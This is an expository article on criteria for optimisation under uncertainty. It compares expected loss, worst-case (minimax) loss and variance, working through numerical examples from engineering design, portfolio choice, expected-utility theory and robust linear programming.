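# Expected, worst-case and variance-penalised objectives for optimisation under uncertainty

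## Choosing a design before its conditions are known

Optimisation under uncertainty is the part of mathematical optimisation that deals with choices whose results depend on conditions not yet known. For example, an engineer chooses the shape of a bracket before knowing what loads it will carry, and an investor divides money among assets before knowing their returns. What they choose is called the design, written $x$. A design can also be a recipe, a control policy or a trained model.

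A disturbance $d$ is any departure from the planned conditions, either in the design itself (a hole half a millimetre off centre) or in its environment (a hotter summer than expected from past records). The loss $f(x,d)$ measures how badly design $x$ performs under disturbance $d$, so lower is better. Much of the literature instead maximises a reward or "fitness", which is equivalent to minimising a loss of the opposite sign, so the same rule is called "maximin" in some works and "minimax" in others.

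When nothing departs from plan, $d=0$ and the loss is $f(x,0)$, the nominal performance of the design. Ordinary optimisation minimises only this loss, so it can miss poor performance under other conditions. *Efficient Robust Optimization via an Adaptive Mono-Level Gaussian Process Surrogate* (2026) compares a structure optimised for a purely horizontal load with one optimised for a load that could vary. Under varying loads, the nominal optimum developed high stresses in its diagonal part, while the robust design showed no such concentration.

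*Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cake recipe. Professionals develop the recipe with exact measures and consistent equipment, but people bake it at home with rough tablespoon measures and ovens whose temperature drifts. Because the aim is a good home-baked cake, a recipe that tolerates imprecise measuring may be better, even if the professionals could make a slightly finer cake with another.

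### Why a ranking needs a criterion

If only nominal performance counted, each design would have one loss, and an optimiser could rank designs by it. When the disturbance can vary, each design has a loss for every possible disturbance, and two designs often have no natural order. A recipe that does better than another at every oven temperature is clearly better, but more often one does better in an accurate oven and the other in a hot one. The optimiser then needs a rule that reduces each design's losses to one number, or at most a few.

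*Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures under Input Uncertainty* (2025) writes such a rule as $F(x)=\rho(f(x,w))$, where $w$ is an environmental variable that the designer cannot control. The measure $\rho$ reduces all the losses of a design $x$ to a single value, such as the average loss, the worst loss or a quantile.

The choice of $\rho$ can matter a great deal. Kruisselbrink (2012), in *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, treats it as part of stating the problem, a question to ask separately for every objective and every constraint, and constructs a one-dimensional loss to show why. For $x$ between 0 and 10,

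$$f(x)=1+f_1(x)-1.8\,e^{-(x-5)^2/0.2}-2\,e^{-(x-7)^2/0.1},$$

where $f_1(x)=\left(\frac{x-4}{5}\right)^2$ below $x=4$ and $f_1(x)=1$ from there on. The curve slopes gently down to a loss of about 1 at $x=4$, jumps to about 2, and then has two pits in the high ground, a fairly wide one at 5 and a deeper, narrower one at 7. Now let the realised value of $x$ miss its target by anything up to 0.5 in either direction, all errors being equally likely.

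The three criteria lead to quite different designs. Nominal loss is lowest at the bottom of the narrow pit, where it is almost exactly 0. Average loss is lower in the wider pit, at about 0.74 for a design aimed at 5, compared with about 0.91 for one aimed at 7 in the narrow pit. Worst-case loss is lowest for a design aimed at roughly 3.5, on the gentle slope just clear of the jump. It is about 1.04 there, compared with about 1.48 for a design aimed at 5 and 1.84 for one aimed at 7.

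The size of the disturbance also affects which design is best. As Kruisselbrink widens the range of errors from 0 to 2, the best design sometimes shifts gradually and sometimes jumps to another region of the design space. It jumps three times under the average and twice under the worst case. An engineer who uses the right criterion but misjudges the tolerances can therefore still choose a design in the wrong region.

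### Where the uncertainty enters

Uncertainty can enter the calculation at several points, and the remedy depends on which. Manufacturing error disturbs the design variables, so the designer specifies $x$ but the workshop delivers $x+\delta$, and the loss is $f(x+\delta)$. A changing environment leaves $x$ unchanged but shifts some parameter that the designer had treated as a constant. Both are disturbances in the sense defined above. In noisy measurement, the design and its surroundings are exactly as planned, but the instrument (or a simulation with random elements) returns $f(x)+z$, where $z$ changes from one reading to the next. Model error comes from replacing the real system with a model that gives the wrong loss.

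A real problem can have most of these at once. Kruisselbrink describes the design of a deep-drawing process, in which a press forms sheet metal into a shape. The press can apply its punch and binder forces only with limited precision. The thickness of the metal blank fluctuates, and nobody knows the friction coefficient exactly. The finite-element software that engineers use to test candidate settings does not quite match the real press. In computer-aided drug design, the program that predicts how well a molecule binds to its target is approximate and also gives random outputs, so it combines model error with noise.

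Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, explain why noise and disturbance are different problems, even though an optimiser often handles both by averaging over random draws. Noise is added to the loss. If its mean is zero, the average of many readings approaches the true $f(x)$, and the standard deviation of that average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. A disturbance changes the input to the loss function, so the average depends on the shape of $f$ around $x$.

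With $f(x)=x^2$, the design $x=0$ has a loss of 0. If measurements of that loss have noise with mean 0 and variance 1, the readings scatter around 0, and averaging enough of them reveals the true loss. If the measurements are instead exact but the deployed design is off by a $\delta$ with that same distribution, the loss is $\delta^2$, which averages 1. More samples estimate this average more precisely but don't reduce it, because the deployed design really incurs the loss. Jin and Branke point out that the average loss under a zero-mean disturbance equals the undisturbed loss only when $f$ is linear.

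The two problems also differ in the information available during the search. Under unavoidable noise, the optimiser can never evaluate a candidate accurately. When the disturbance comes only after deployment, we usually assume that $f$ is exact and repeatable during the search, and the difficulty is covering all the disturbances that might follow. The designer can then choose which disturbances to try and use the same ones for every candidate. Later sections discuss what this saves.

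Where the search takes place can determine which class a problem belongs to. If the engineers optimise on a simulator, errors in the design variables appear only later, when the design is built. If they experiment on the physical system, the same errors are present in every trial, and unless the engineers can measure these errors afterwards, they cannot distinguish them from noise in the loss. Kinnunen and colleagues build their method on this distinction. They assume undisturbed inputs during the search and disturbed ones afterwards, whereas an earlier method with an identical objective assumed disturbed inputs from the start.

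A surrogate is a quick approximation that an optimiser fits to a limited number of resource-intensive evaluations. Its model error is fixed once it has been built, so repeated queries at the same $x$ return the same wrong value. Jin and Branke conclude that resampling cannot reduce this error and that the optimiser has to use the true loss function for at least some evaluations. Some model errors can be recast as disturbances. For example, an unknown friction coefficient can be treated as an environmental parameter with a range of possible values. An equation of the wrong form is harder to treat that way.

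Jin and Branke also list losses that change over time, where the optimiser has to track the best design as it moves. This assumes that the designer can keep changing $x$, whereas the criteria compared here are for a designer who has to commit to one $x$.

### Known probabilities or a bare set

After deciding what can vary, the designer has to describe how it varies. One way is to use a probability distribution, such as a normal distribution for the load on the bracket, with mean 100 newtons and standard deviation 8 newtons. Another is to use an uncertainty set, which is the collection of disturbances that a design is required to face, such as all loads between 80 and 120 newtons. An uncertainty set does not include probabilities, so the designer can use it to calculate a design's worst-case performance but not its average performance.

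Kruisselbrink arranges these descriptions by how much the modeller knows. The modeller knows both the range and the probabilities with a distribution, but only the range with a set. Fuzzy descriptions, which grade values by how plausible they seem, suit cases where even the range is in doubt. Engineers often connect this to the difference between aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness that no further study will remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more information could reduce. Kruisselbrink leaves the modeller to decide which uncertainties are aleatory and which are epistemic. This seems sensible, since the optimiser uses only the mathematical description.

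A normal distribution gives some probability to loads of any size, so a set containing every possible load would be unbounded, and for many designs the worst loss would be too. Common practice when turning a distribution into a set is to cut it off, for instance at six standard deviations either side of the mean, and to use the remaining range as the set. The worst case then depends on the cut-off, which is a matter of judgement.

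According to *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025), designers usually turn to the worst case when they know only a bound on the size of the disturbance, and prefer probabilistic methods when they know more about the uncertain parameters. There is also a middle ground between the two. *A survey of nonlinear robust optimization* notes that an uncertainty set can be a box, polyhedron or ellipsoid of parameter values, but it can also be a family of probability distributions.

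Information is not the only consideration, however. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, contrast stochastic optimisation, which starts from probabilities, with robust optimisation, which asks for

$$\min_x f_0(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_i(x,u_i)\le 0\ \text{ for all } u_i\in\mathcal{U}_i,$$

where $\mathcal{U}_i$ is the uncertainty set for the $i$-th constraint. They argue that a set can be worth using even when a distribution exists, because the resulting problem is often far easier to solve.

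Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of an investor who divides money among ten risky assets and cash, and who cares about expected return and the probability of losing money. Their data were 300 past monthly returns. They solved the problem exactly, as a stochastic program, at eight levels of expected return. They also solved 600 robust versions, using three shapes of uncertainty set at 200 sizes each. One shape was an ellipsoid around the mean return $\hat r$, containing every $r$ with $(r-\hat r)'\Sigma^{-1}(r-\hat r)\le\gamma^2$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the returns. At $\gamma=0$ this set contains only the mean return, so the investor plans for nominal conditions.

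The eight exact problems took about 5.2 hours to solve, and the 600 robust ones took a bit under ten minutes. When the historical data were exactly right, the exact solutions did best, but their largest advantage was a loss probability 2 to 3% lower. Bertsimas and colleagues then multiplied every return by a random factor within 2% of 1, and at least one of the robust portfolios beat the exact solution at every level of return. The steadiest portfolios came from a set that limits how far the returns can fall in total, and they had looked rather conservative on the original data. This was a single random trial, though Bertsimas and colleagues call such results typical. It suggests that using a precise but slightly wrong distribution can lead to worse designs than using a cruder set.

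### Where the criteria came from

The criteria developed in separate fields. Abraham Wald, a mathematician who turned to statistics around 1938, introduced the minimisation of maximum risk in a 1939 paper, and his 1950 book connected it with two-person zero-sum games, as Harold Freeman recounts in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008). Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. In finance, Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, rejected the rule of maximising expected return because it never ranks a diversified portfolio above every undiversified one, and proposed treating expected return as desirable and its variance as undesirable. In Japan in the 1950s and 1960s, the engineer Genichi Taguchi looked for settings of the parameters a manufacturer controls that would make a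 product insensitive to those it does not. His procedure tests each control setting under a planned series of noise conditions, then combines the mean and variance of the results into one "signal-to-noise ratio", as Ullah (2023) describes in *Model-Assisted Robust Optimization for Continuous Black-Box Problems*. Few people outside Japan knew of this approach until the 1980s. A 1980 experiment on chip fabrication at AT&T Bell Laboratories used it, and it has since been called "robust design", according to *Quality Control, Robust Design and the Taguchi Method* (1989). Operations researchers had meanwhile developed stochastic optimisation from a 1955 paper by George Dantzig, and work on robust optimisation with uncertainty sets began to grow rapidly in the late 1990s. Researchers in evolutionary computation, which searches by mutating and selecting candidate designs, took up the subject at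 about the same time; the earliest papers on expected performance that Kruisselbrink cites date from 1997 and 1998.

This history has left the word "robust" with several meanings, so two engineers who agree that a design should be robust may still want different designs. In operations research, a robust solution usually guards against the worst case in a set of possible conditions. For Taguchi, a robust product is one whose performance hardly varies. Jin and Branke found in 2005 that most research on robust solutions in evolutionary computation optimised the expected value.

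### Four designs, four winners

Suppose, for example, that the disturbance is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, each with probability one fifth, where 0 represents the planned conditions. For a criterion that ignores probabilities, these five values form the uncertainty set. Four candidate designs have the losses below. The variance is the average squared distance of a design's five losses from their mean.

| Design | d = −2 | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | Mean | Worst | Variance |
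|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 8.4 | 14 | 27.44 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 3 | 11 | 16 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 5 | 0.24 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Design A has the best nominal performance, with a loss of 0 in the $d=0$ column. B has the lowest mean loss, 3, and C has the lowest worst-case loss, 5. Ranking by variance alone puts D first, with a variance of 0, although D has a higher loss than C under all five disturbances.

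## Expected performance

The expected performance of a design is its average loss over all disturbances, with each disturbance weighted by its probability. If disturbance $d$ has probability density $p(d)$, the expected loss of design $x$ is

$$F(x)=\int f(x,d)\,p(d)\,\mathrm{d}d.$$

For a finite list of disturbances, the integral becomes a sum. The mean column of the table above is calculated this way, with a weight of one fifth on each of the five disturbances.

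### Averaging as smoothing

When the disturbance is an error $\delta$ in the design variables themselves, the formula becomes

$$F(x)=\int f(x+\delta)\,p(\delta)\,\mathrm{d}\delta,$$

so the expected loss at $x$ is a weighted average of the undisturbed losses around $x$. If all errors up to 0.5 in either direction are equally likely, $F$ is a moving average of $f$ over a window of width 1. Kruisselbrink points out that with normally distributed errors this is a Gaussian filter, the operation that image software uses to blur photographs. Blurring fills in pits and wears down peaks, so $F$ never goes below the lowest value of $f$ or above the highest. The smoother surface is usually easier to search, although Jin and Branke warn that disturbances can also create local optima that $f$ did not have. The optimiser has to estimate each value of $F$ from several evaluations of $f$, which a later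 section covers.

For small errors there is a simple approximation. Suppose $\delta$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. A Taylor expansion around $x$ gives

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)+\delta f'(x)+\tfrac12\delta^2 f''(x)+\dots$$

Now average each term. The average of $\delta$ is 0 and the average of $\delta^2$ is $s^2$, which leaves

$$F(x)\approx f(x)+\tfrac12 s^2 f''(x).$$

The slope $f'(x)$ drops out because it raises the loss for an error in one direction by as much as it lowers the loss for an equal error in the other. The curvature $f''(x)$ remains. At a minimum, errors in both directions raise the loss, and they raise it more when the curvature is larger. For $f(x)=x^2$, the curvature is 2 everywhere and the formula gives $x^2+s^2$, which is exact.

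A design on a steep slope can have an average loss equal to its nominal loss even though its actual loss varies a great deal. In the first-order formulas of *Robust design optimization of structures with multimodal responses using Taylor expansions* (Kriegesmann, Krüger and colleagues, 2025), the mean is the nominal value and the slope affects only the variance. The slope does affect some other kinds of average. *Zeroth-Order Sharpness-Aware Learning with Exponential Tilting* (2025) starts from the same expansion but averages exponentials of the loss, and the slope then stays in the result.

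With many design variables and independent errors of equal size, the sum of the curvatures along every axis (the trace of the Hessian) replaces $f''$. Machine-learning researchers use this version with a neural network's weights as the design variables. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) defines a network's average-case sharpness as the expected rise in its training loss when random errors disturb the weights. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) scales each error to the size of its weight and shows that the expected rise divided by $s^2$ tends to half the trace of a correspondingly scaled Hessian as $s$ approaches zero.

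The approximation is accurate only when the errors are small compared with the distance over which the curvature changes. In Kruisselbrink's two-pit loss from the previous section, the curvature is 40 at the bottom of the narrow pit and 18 at the bottom of the wide one. For errors of up to 0.1 in either direction, the approximation gives average losses of 0.067 for the narrow pit and 0.230 for the wide one, and the exact values are 0.065 and 0.230. For errors of up to 0.5, it gives 1.67 and 0.95, well above the exact 0.91 and 0.74.

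A jump in the loss causes a different kind of error. In an example by Kriegesmann and colleagues, the input is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 2, and the response is linear on either side of a sudden drop at 1. Expanding around the mean input of 1.25 gives an average of 0.688, but the true average is 0.917. Adding the curvature term doesn't change the estimate, because both lines have zero curvature. Splitting the input range at the jump, expanding separately in each part and weighting the results by their probabilities, one third and two thirds, gives the true average, but the engineer has to know where the jump is. Such jumps are a practical concern in thin curved structures, which may buckle in different ways depending on small imperfections.

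### How the best design moves

Smoothing can leave the best design unchanged or move it a long way. Paenke, Branke and Jin distinguished four cases in 2006, and Kruisselbrink plots an example of each.

In the simplest case, the identical optimum, the loss is a symmetrical bowl, and averaging raises it without moving its lowest point. With a neighbourhood optimum, the lowest point shifts to one side but stays in the same valley. For example, if the loss rises steeply to the right of the minimum and gently to the left, aiming slightly left adds little loss and keeps most errors away from the steep side. The loss $f(x)=e^x-x$ has this shape. Its minimum is at 0, but under normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the minimum of the average is at $-s^2/2$.

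A local-global flip needs two valleys, one deep and narrow and the other shallower and wide. The deep valley has better expected performance when errors are small, but larger errors often land outside it, and the wide valley then does better on average. In the two-pit example, this happens when errors reach about 0.27 in either direction. The curvature formula gives about 0.23, which is reasonably close for such a simple rule.

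In a max-min flip, the best design on average sits on a local peak of the undisturbed loss. This can happen in a valley with a flat floor, steep walls and a thin, low ridge along the middle. Suppose the loss is 0 on the floor, 10 beyond the walls at −1 and 1, and 1 on the ridge, which is 0.2 wide and centred at 0. All errors of up to 1 in either direction are equally likely. A design aimed at the centre of the ridge lands on the ridge a tenth of the time and on the floor otherwise, so its average loss is 0.1. A design aimed at 0.5 has a nominal loss of 0, but a quarter of its errors take it past the wall, and its average loss is 2.6.

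Kruisselbrink prefers to classify the moves as the gradual shifts or sudden jumps described in the previous section. After a gradual shift, the best design is a "shifted" optimum, and the optimiser mainly has to locate it precisely. After a jump, the best design is an "emergent" optimum, and the optimiser has to explore widely enough to find the right valley.

### The argument from repetition

Design B in the table has a mean loss of 3, but its loss in any single use is either 1 or 11. The usual reason for caring about the mean is that the designer will face many uses. Rockafellar and Royset (2015), in *Engineering Decisions Under Risk-Averseness*, give the well-known justification that someone who faces many independent events will have an average cost per event close to the expected cost. By the law of large numbers, the probability that the average loss lies within any chosen distance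 of the expected loss approaches 1 as the number of independent repetitions grows.

The argument assumes many independent repetitions, losses that add up, a correct probability distribution, and a loss scale that measures what the designer cares about.

The protection gained from shipping many units depends on how independent their disturbances are. Suppose a manufacturer will ship 100 units of either B or C, and each unit faces its own independent disturbance. The expected total losses are 300 for B and 440 for C, and the chance that B's total exceeds C's is below one in a thousand. Now suppose all 100 units are in the same town and face the same weather. There is a one-in-five chance that every unit of B has a loss of 11, for a total of 1,100, while C's total is 500. The expected totals are the same as before, but shipping 100 units now gives no more protection against B doing worse than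 C than shipping one.

Medical treatment has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a patient who is still ill after a course of antibiotics. The next course is more likely to fail because resistant bacteria may have spread.

Other decisions, such as choosing a career or a spouse, come only once or a few times, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear why a fact about long series should bear on them. This is partly answered by the fact that different decisions can balance one another. A government with thousands of structures builds each of them once, but the average cost is still a good guide if the risks are independent and no structure dominates the total. This does not help the owner of a single dam whose failure would bankrupt them. Even in a long series,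 the law of large numbers makes it only highly probable, not certain, that the average result will be close to the expected one.

Averaging also requires that losses in one case can be offset by gains in another. Money saved on one bridge can cover an overrun on another, but low stress in one bridge does not make up for a crack in another. Rockafellar and Royset conclude that limiting the average makes little sense for quantities such as stress, displacement and crack size, since a response that is tolerable only on average is usually unacceptable.

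### Losses that compound

Some results multiply from one round to the next. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, consider a gambler who repeatedly tosses a fair coin and whose wealth grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails. Take the loss to be minus the gambler's wealth. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, since $(1.5+0.6)/2=1.05$, so a gambler who minimises expected loss always plays. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, which is a fall of about 5% a round. Starting from $100, the results are:

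| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of ending below $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 | 75% |
| 20 | $265 | $35 | 75% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 86% |

A few very lucky gamblers account for the high mean. After 100 rounds, only about 1% of gamblers have at least the mean.

The law of large numbers applies here to the logarithm of wealth, whose changes add from round to round. The expected change is $\frac12\ln1.5+\frac12\ln0.6\approx-0.053$ per round, so a gambler who uses minus the logarithm of wealth as the loss refuses the gamble.

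In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) argue that an expected value is meaningful only if the decision-maker actually has many parallel results to pool, or if the average over possibilities equals the average over time. They propose maximising the growth of wealth over time instead. This means averaging wealth when gains add, and the logarithm of wealth when they multiply.

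Economists have been hostile to this programme. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, derives the same growth rates but disputes what follows from them. An investor dividing money between a safe asset with return $r$ and a risky one with expected return $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$ maximises growth by putting a fraction $(\mu-r)/\sigma^2$ of wealth into the risky asset. Standard expected-utility theory gives $(\mu-r)/(\gamma\sigma^2)$, where $\gamma$ measures the investor's aversion to risk, so the two agree only when $\gamma=1$. With an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, the growth rule puts 125% of wealth into the risky asset, with the extra 25% borrowed, while an investor with $\gamma=3$ would put in about 42%. Toda's main complaint is that the growth approach yields few testable predictions and cannot solve ordinary problems of saving and consumption. In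 a revision dated September 2026, Peters and Adamou extend the approach beyond purely additive and multiplicative gains. They also predict that people's apparent attitude to risk should change when the way their wealth grows changes, and cite experiments that found such changes.

The two sides agree on the arithmetic, and a designer can use it without settling the dispute. When each result determines how much is at stake in the next, the average raw loss is a poor guide to the outcome of a single long run. Using the logarithm corrects for this, but it also makes long-run growth the goal, and a cautious investor may reasonably have a different one.

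Ruin is more extreme because it ends the series. If a process has a 1% chance each year of destroying the plant, the plant survives a century with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, however good its average year is.

### Disasters missing from the data

The accuracy of an expected value depends on the probabilities used to compute it, and those of rare disasters are the hardest to estimate. Suppose that a flood with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 causes a loss of 10,000. It adds 10 to the expected yearly loss. The probability that fifty years of records contain no such flood is $0.999^{50}$, or about 95%, so a designer who averages the records will usually miss the whole 10. If the records contain one flood, the designer will estimate its probability at 1 in 50 and its contribution at 200. Either estimate could easily reverse the ranking of two designs.

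Expected performance cannot rank designs whose losses have an infinite mean. Peters and Adamou recall a gamble that Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in 1713, in which huge payoffs are just common enough that the expected value does not exist. Losses with the same pattern would have an infinite mean.

The average also doesn't reflect how well the evidence supports the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* describes a person offered bets on three tennis matches. She knows that the players in the first are evenly matched, knows nothing about those in the second, and knows that one player in the third is much better but not which one. She should presumably give each player an even chance in all three matches, yet it seems reasonable to bet only on the first. Rockafellar and Royset show that a designer who cares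 only about averages but doubts the distribution will choose like someone who trusts it and dislikes risk (see the section on criteria between the average and the worst case).

### Good results that offset bad ones

Design B has the lowest average loss in the table, 3, because four losses of 1 offset one loss of 11. A design with a loss of 3 under every disturbance would have the same average. B's worst loss could even rise to 15 without changing the average if the other four fell to 0. Jin and Branke report this as an argument against using expected performance alone, because a design with highly variable results may be mistaken for a robust one.

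Whether this offsetting is a fault depends on the situation. For the manufacturer with 100 independent units, the savings on about eighty units make up for the bad results of the other twenty. Someone who builds only one unit has no other savings to offset a loss of 11.

### Putting the aversion into the loss scale

Defenders of the average can reply that the loss scale is wrong. If a loss of 11 is much more than eleven times as bad as a loss of 1, the designer should rescale the losses to reflect this before averaging. With squared losses, for example, B averages 25 and C averages 19.6, so C is preferred. Expected-utility theory takes this approach, usually with gains instead of losses and a "utility" to be maximised. Daniel Bernoulli argued for it in 1738, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or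 nothing, and a pauper may sensibly refuse, because money matters less to someone who already has plenty. The logarithm in the coin-tossing example is another change of scale.

Maximising expected utility can be justified for a single choice as well as for a long series. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, there is a utility scale on which that person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Only the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Because the scale comes from preferences among gambles, it already includes the person's attitude to risk.

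However, it does not specify which scale to use. If the engineer raises losses to some power before averaging, B has the lowest average for powers up to about 1.7, and C has the lowest for higher powers, including the square. The units of a loss, such as dollars or millimetres, don't determine the right power, so the engineer has to obtain it from someone's preferences. The probabilities must also be right, and errors about rare disasters matter more on a curved scale because it magnifies the largest losses.

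Some also doubt that a utility scale can represent everything people mean by caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin-flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected-utility theory has to describe both drinkers with the same curve, on which a second cup is worth less than the first, although this is false of the drinker who would enjoy both cups equally.

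The economist Matthew Rabin (2000) proved that a utility curve that explains caution about small sums can imply implausible caution about larger ones. Suppose someone would, at any level of wealth, refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If they maximise expected utility, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large, but few people who refuse the first bet would refuse the second.

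Maurice Allais (1953) found a pattern of choices that no utility scale can reproduce. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If the utility of nothing is 0, and the utilities of $1 million and $5 million are $u_1$ and $u_5$, the first preference requires $0.10\,u_5>0.11\,u_1$. The second requires $u_1>0.89\,u_1+0.10\,u_5$, or $0.11\,u_1>0.10\,u_5$, which contradicts the first.

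One defence of expected utility is to describe the outcomes more finely. Winning nothing after giving up a certain million brings regret, so it is a worse outcome than simply winning nothing, and the contradiction disappears. With enough such descriptions, though, the theory would permit any choice. Lara Buchak (2013) instead keeps the utility scale and changes the weights, so that a cautious person gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. This separates the two coffee drinkers and allows Allais's pattern. But it gives up one of the axioms behind expected utility, and critics object that people who violate that axiom may make plans they will later want to abandon.

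## Worst-case performance and regret

The worst-case performance of a design is its largest loss over the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. A designer who ranks designs this way solves

$$\min_x\ \max_{d\in\mathcal{U}} f(x,d),$$

which mathematicians call a minimax problem. In the table of four designs, C is the minimax choice. A disturbance that happens once a century counts exactly as much as one that happens every day, because the uncertainty set has no probabilities. Finding the largest loss usually takes a search of its own, and a later section covers its cost.

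### An opponent who moves second

The formula can be read as a game in which the designer chooses $x$, and then an opponent who has seen $x$ chooses the most damaging disturbance in $\mathcal{U}$. The opponent is just a way of describing the maximum, but it emphasises that the maximum is taken after $x$ is fixed.

If the opponent moved first, the designer could choose the design after seeing the disturbance, and the loss would be $\max_d\min_x f(x,d)$. This is never larger than the minimax loss, because the designer can always ignore the extra information. In the table the two are equal, because an opponent moving first would choose $d=2$ and the designer's best reply would still be C, with a loss of 5.

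The worst-case cost often depends on whether the designer decides before or after learning the uncertain values. Wei (2020), in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, gives an example that we can think of as buying two capacities, $x_1$ and $x_2$, to cover two demands, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The cost is $x_1+x_2$, and the demands can be any non-negative numbers with $a_1^2+a_2^2\le1$. A designer who buys before seeing the demands needs a capacity of 1 for each, because either could reach 1, and pays 2. Buying after seeing them costs only $a_1+a_2$, which is at most $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

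Many engineering problems combine decisions that must be fixed in advance with decisions that can wait. In a chemical plant, for example, a column's diameter is fixed once it is built, but operators can adjust its heating every day. Adjustable robust optimisation lets the designer set the adjustable variables after the uncertain parameters are known. In another of Wei's examples, an uncertain parameter lies anywhere between 0 and 0.9. The guaranteed cost is at least 20 if the designer fixes both variables in advance, and at most 4 if one of them can be set after the parameter is known.

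The opponent could choose a probability distribution instead of a single disturbance, which leads to one of the criteria that lie between the average and the worst case.

### Small disturbances

When the disturbance is a small error $\delta$ in the design variable, with $|\delta|\le r$, the loss is approximately $f(x)+\delta f'(x)$. It is largest at whichever end of the range lies uphill, so the worst-case loss is approximately

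$$f(x)+r\,|f'(x)|.$$

The slope stays in the worst-case formula, unlike in the average, because the opponent always chooses the direction that increases the loss. For $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=3$ with $r=0.1$, the formula gives 9.6 and the exact worst case is 9.61. If all errors up to 0.1 are equally likely, the average loss is 9.003.

With several design variables, the penalty depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. It is $r$ times the sum of the absolute slopes if each variable can be off by up to $r$ independently, and $r$ times the length of the gradient if the errors together must lie in a ball of radius $r$. Wei lists the corresponding formulas for linear constraints, where they are exact.

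At a smooth minimum the slope is zero, so the effect of small errors depends mainly on the curvature. Errors of size up to $r$ raise the worst-case loss by about $\tfrac12r^2f''(x)$, three times as much as they raise the average loss when all errors in that range are equally likely.

In that setting the two criteria even choose the same design if the loss has one design variable and a single valley. The highest loss in the range of errors is then at one end of the range, so the worst case is lowest where the losses at the two ends are equal. The average is lowest there too, because moving the target to the right adds losses at the right end of the range and removes losses at the left end, and the average stops falling when the losses at the two ends are equal. The criteria can disagree in one dimension only if the problem has some other feature, such as a second valley, a jump or unequal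 probabilities.

Kruisselbrink's two-pit loss from the first section has two valleys and a jump. With errors of up to 0.5 in either direction, all equally likely, the three criteria give:

| Target | Nominal loss | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (narrow pit) | 0.00 | 0.91 | 1.84 |
| 5 (wide pit) | 0.20 | 0.74 | 1.48 |
| Just below 3.5 (gentle slope) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

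In both pits, the worst errors leave the design well up the side. On the slope, the range runs from 3 to just short of 4, and the highest loss is 1.04, at the left end. Moving the target right would lower that loss, but if the range reached $x=4$, the highest loss would jump to about 1.99. The minimax design therefore puts the target as far right as it can go while keeping the range short of that point. Its worst-case loss is 0.44 lower than that of the design in the wide pit, and its average loss is 0.27 higher.

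### Data errors of 0.1%

Engineers apply the same reasoning to constraints, such as a stress limit, which a design must satisfy for every disturbance in the set. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) shows how badly a nominal optimum can fail this requirement. Its example is PILOT4, a problem from the public test library NETLIB with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. PILOT4 is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are weighted sums of the variables.

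One constraint requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.387405, with weights such as −15.79081 and −84.644257. Weights like these usually describe a technical process or a forecast, and Ben-Tal and colleagues assume them to be accurate to three or four digits at most. When they took the optimal solution from a commercial solver and let each uncertain weight be wrong by up to 0.1%, the sum could fall short by 104.9, or about 450% of the required value.

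Such a small error can do this because large terms nearly cancel. At the solver's solution, the sum has one positive term of about 104,958 and seven negative terms that total about −104,935, which leaves the required 23.4. The weight on the positive term is exactly 1 and presumably certain, but errors of 0.1% in the weights on the negative terms can change the sum by as much as 104.9.

Random errors are enough to violate this constraint. When Ben-Tal and colleagues drew the errors independently and uniformly within 0.1%, the constraint failed in half of 1,000 trials. In 18% of the trials, the sum fell short by more than 150% of the required value. About half of such errors violate the constraint because the nominal solution leaves no slack in it.

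PILOT4 was the most extreme example, but not the only one. In 13 of the 90 NETLIB problems cited, errors of just 0.01% could make the nominal optimum violate some constraint by more than 50%. However, robust solutions that satisfied the constraints for all errors of up to 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% in every one of these problems.

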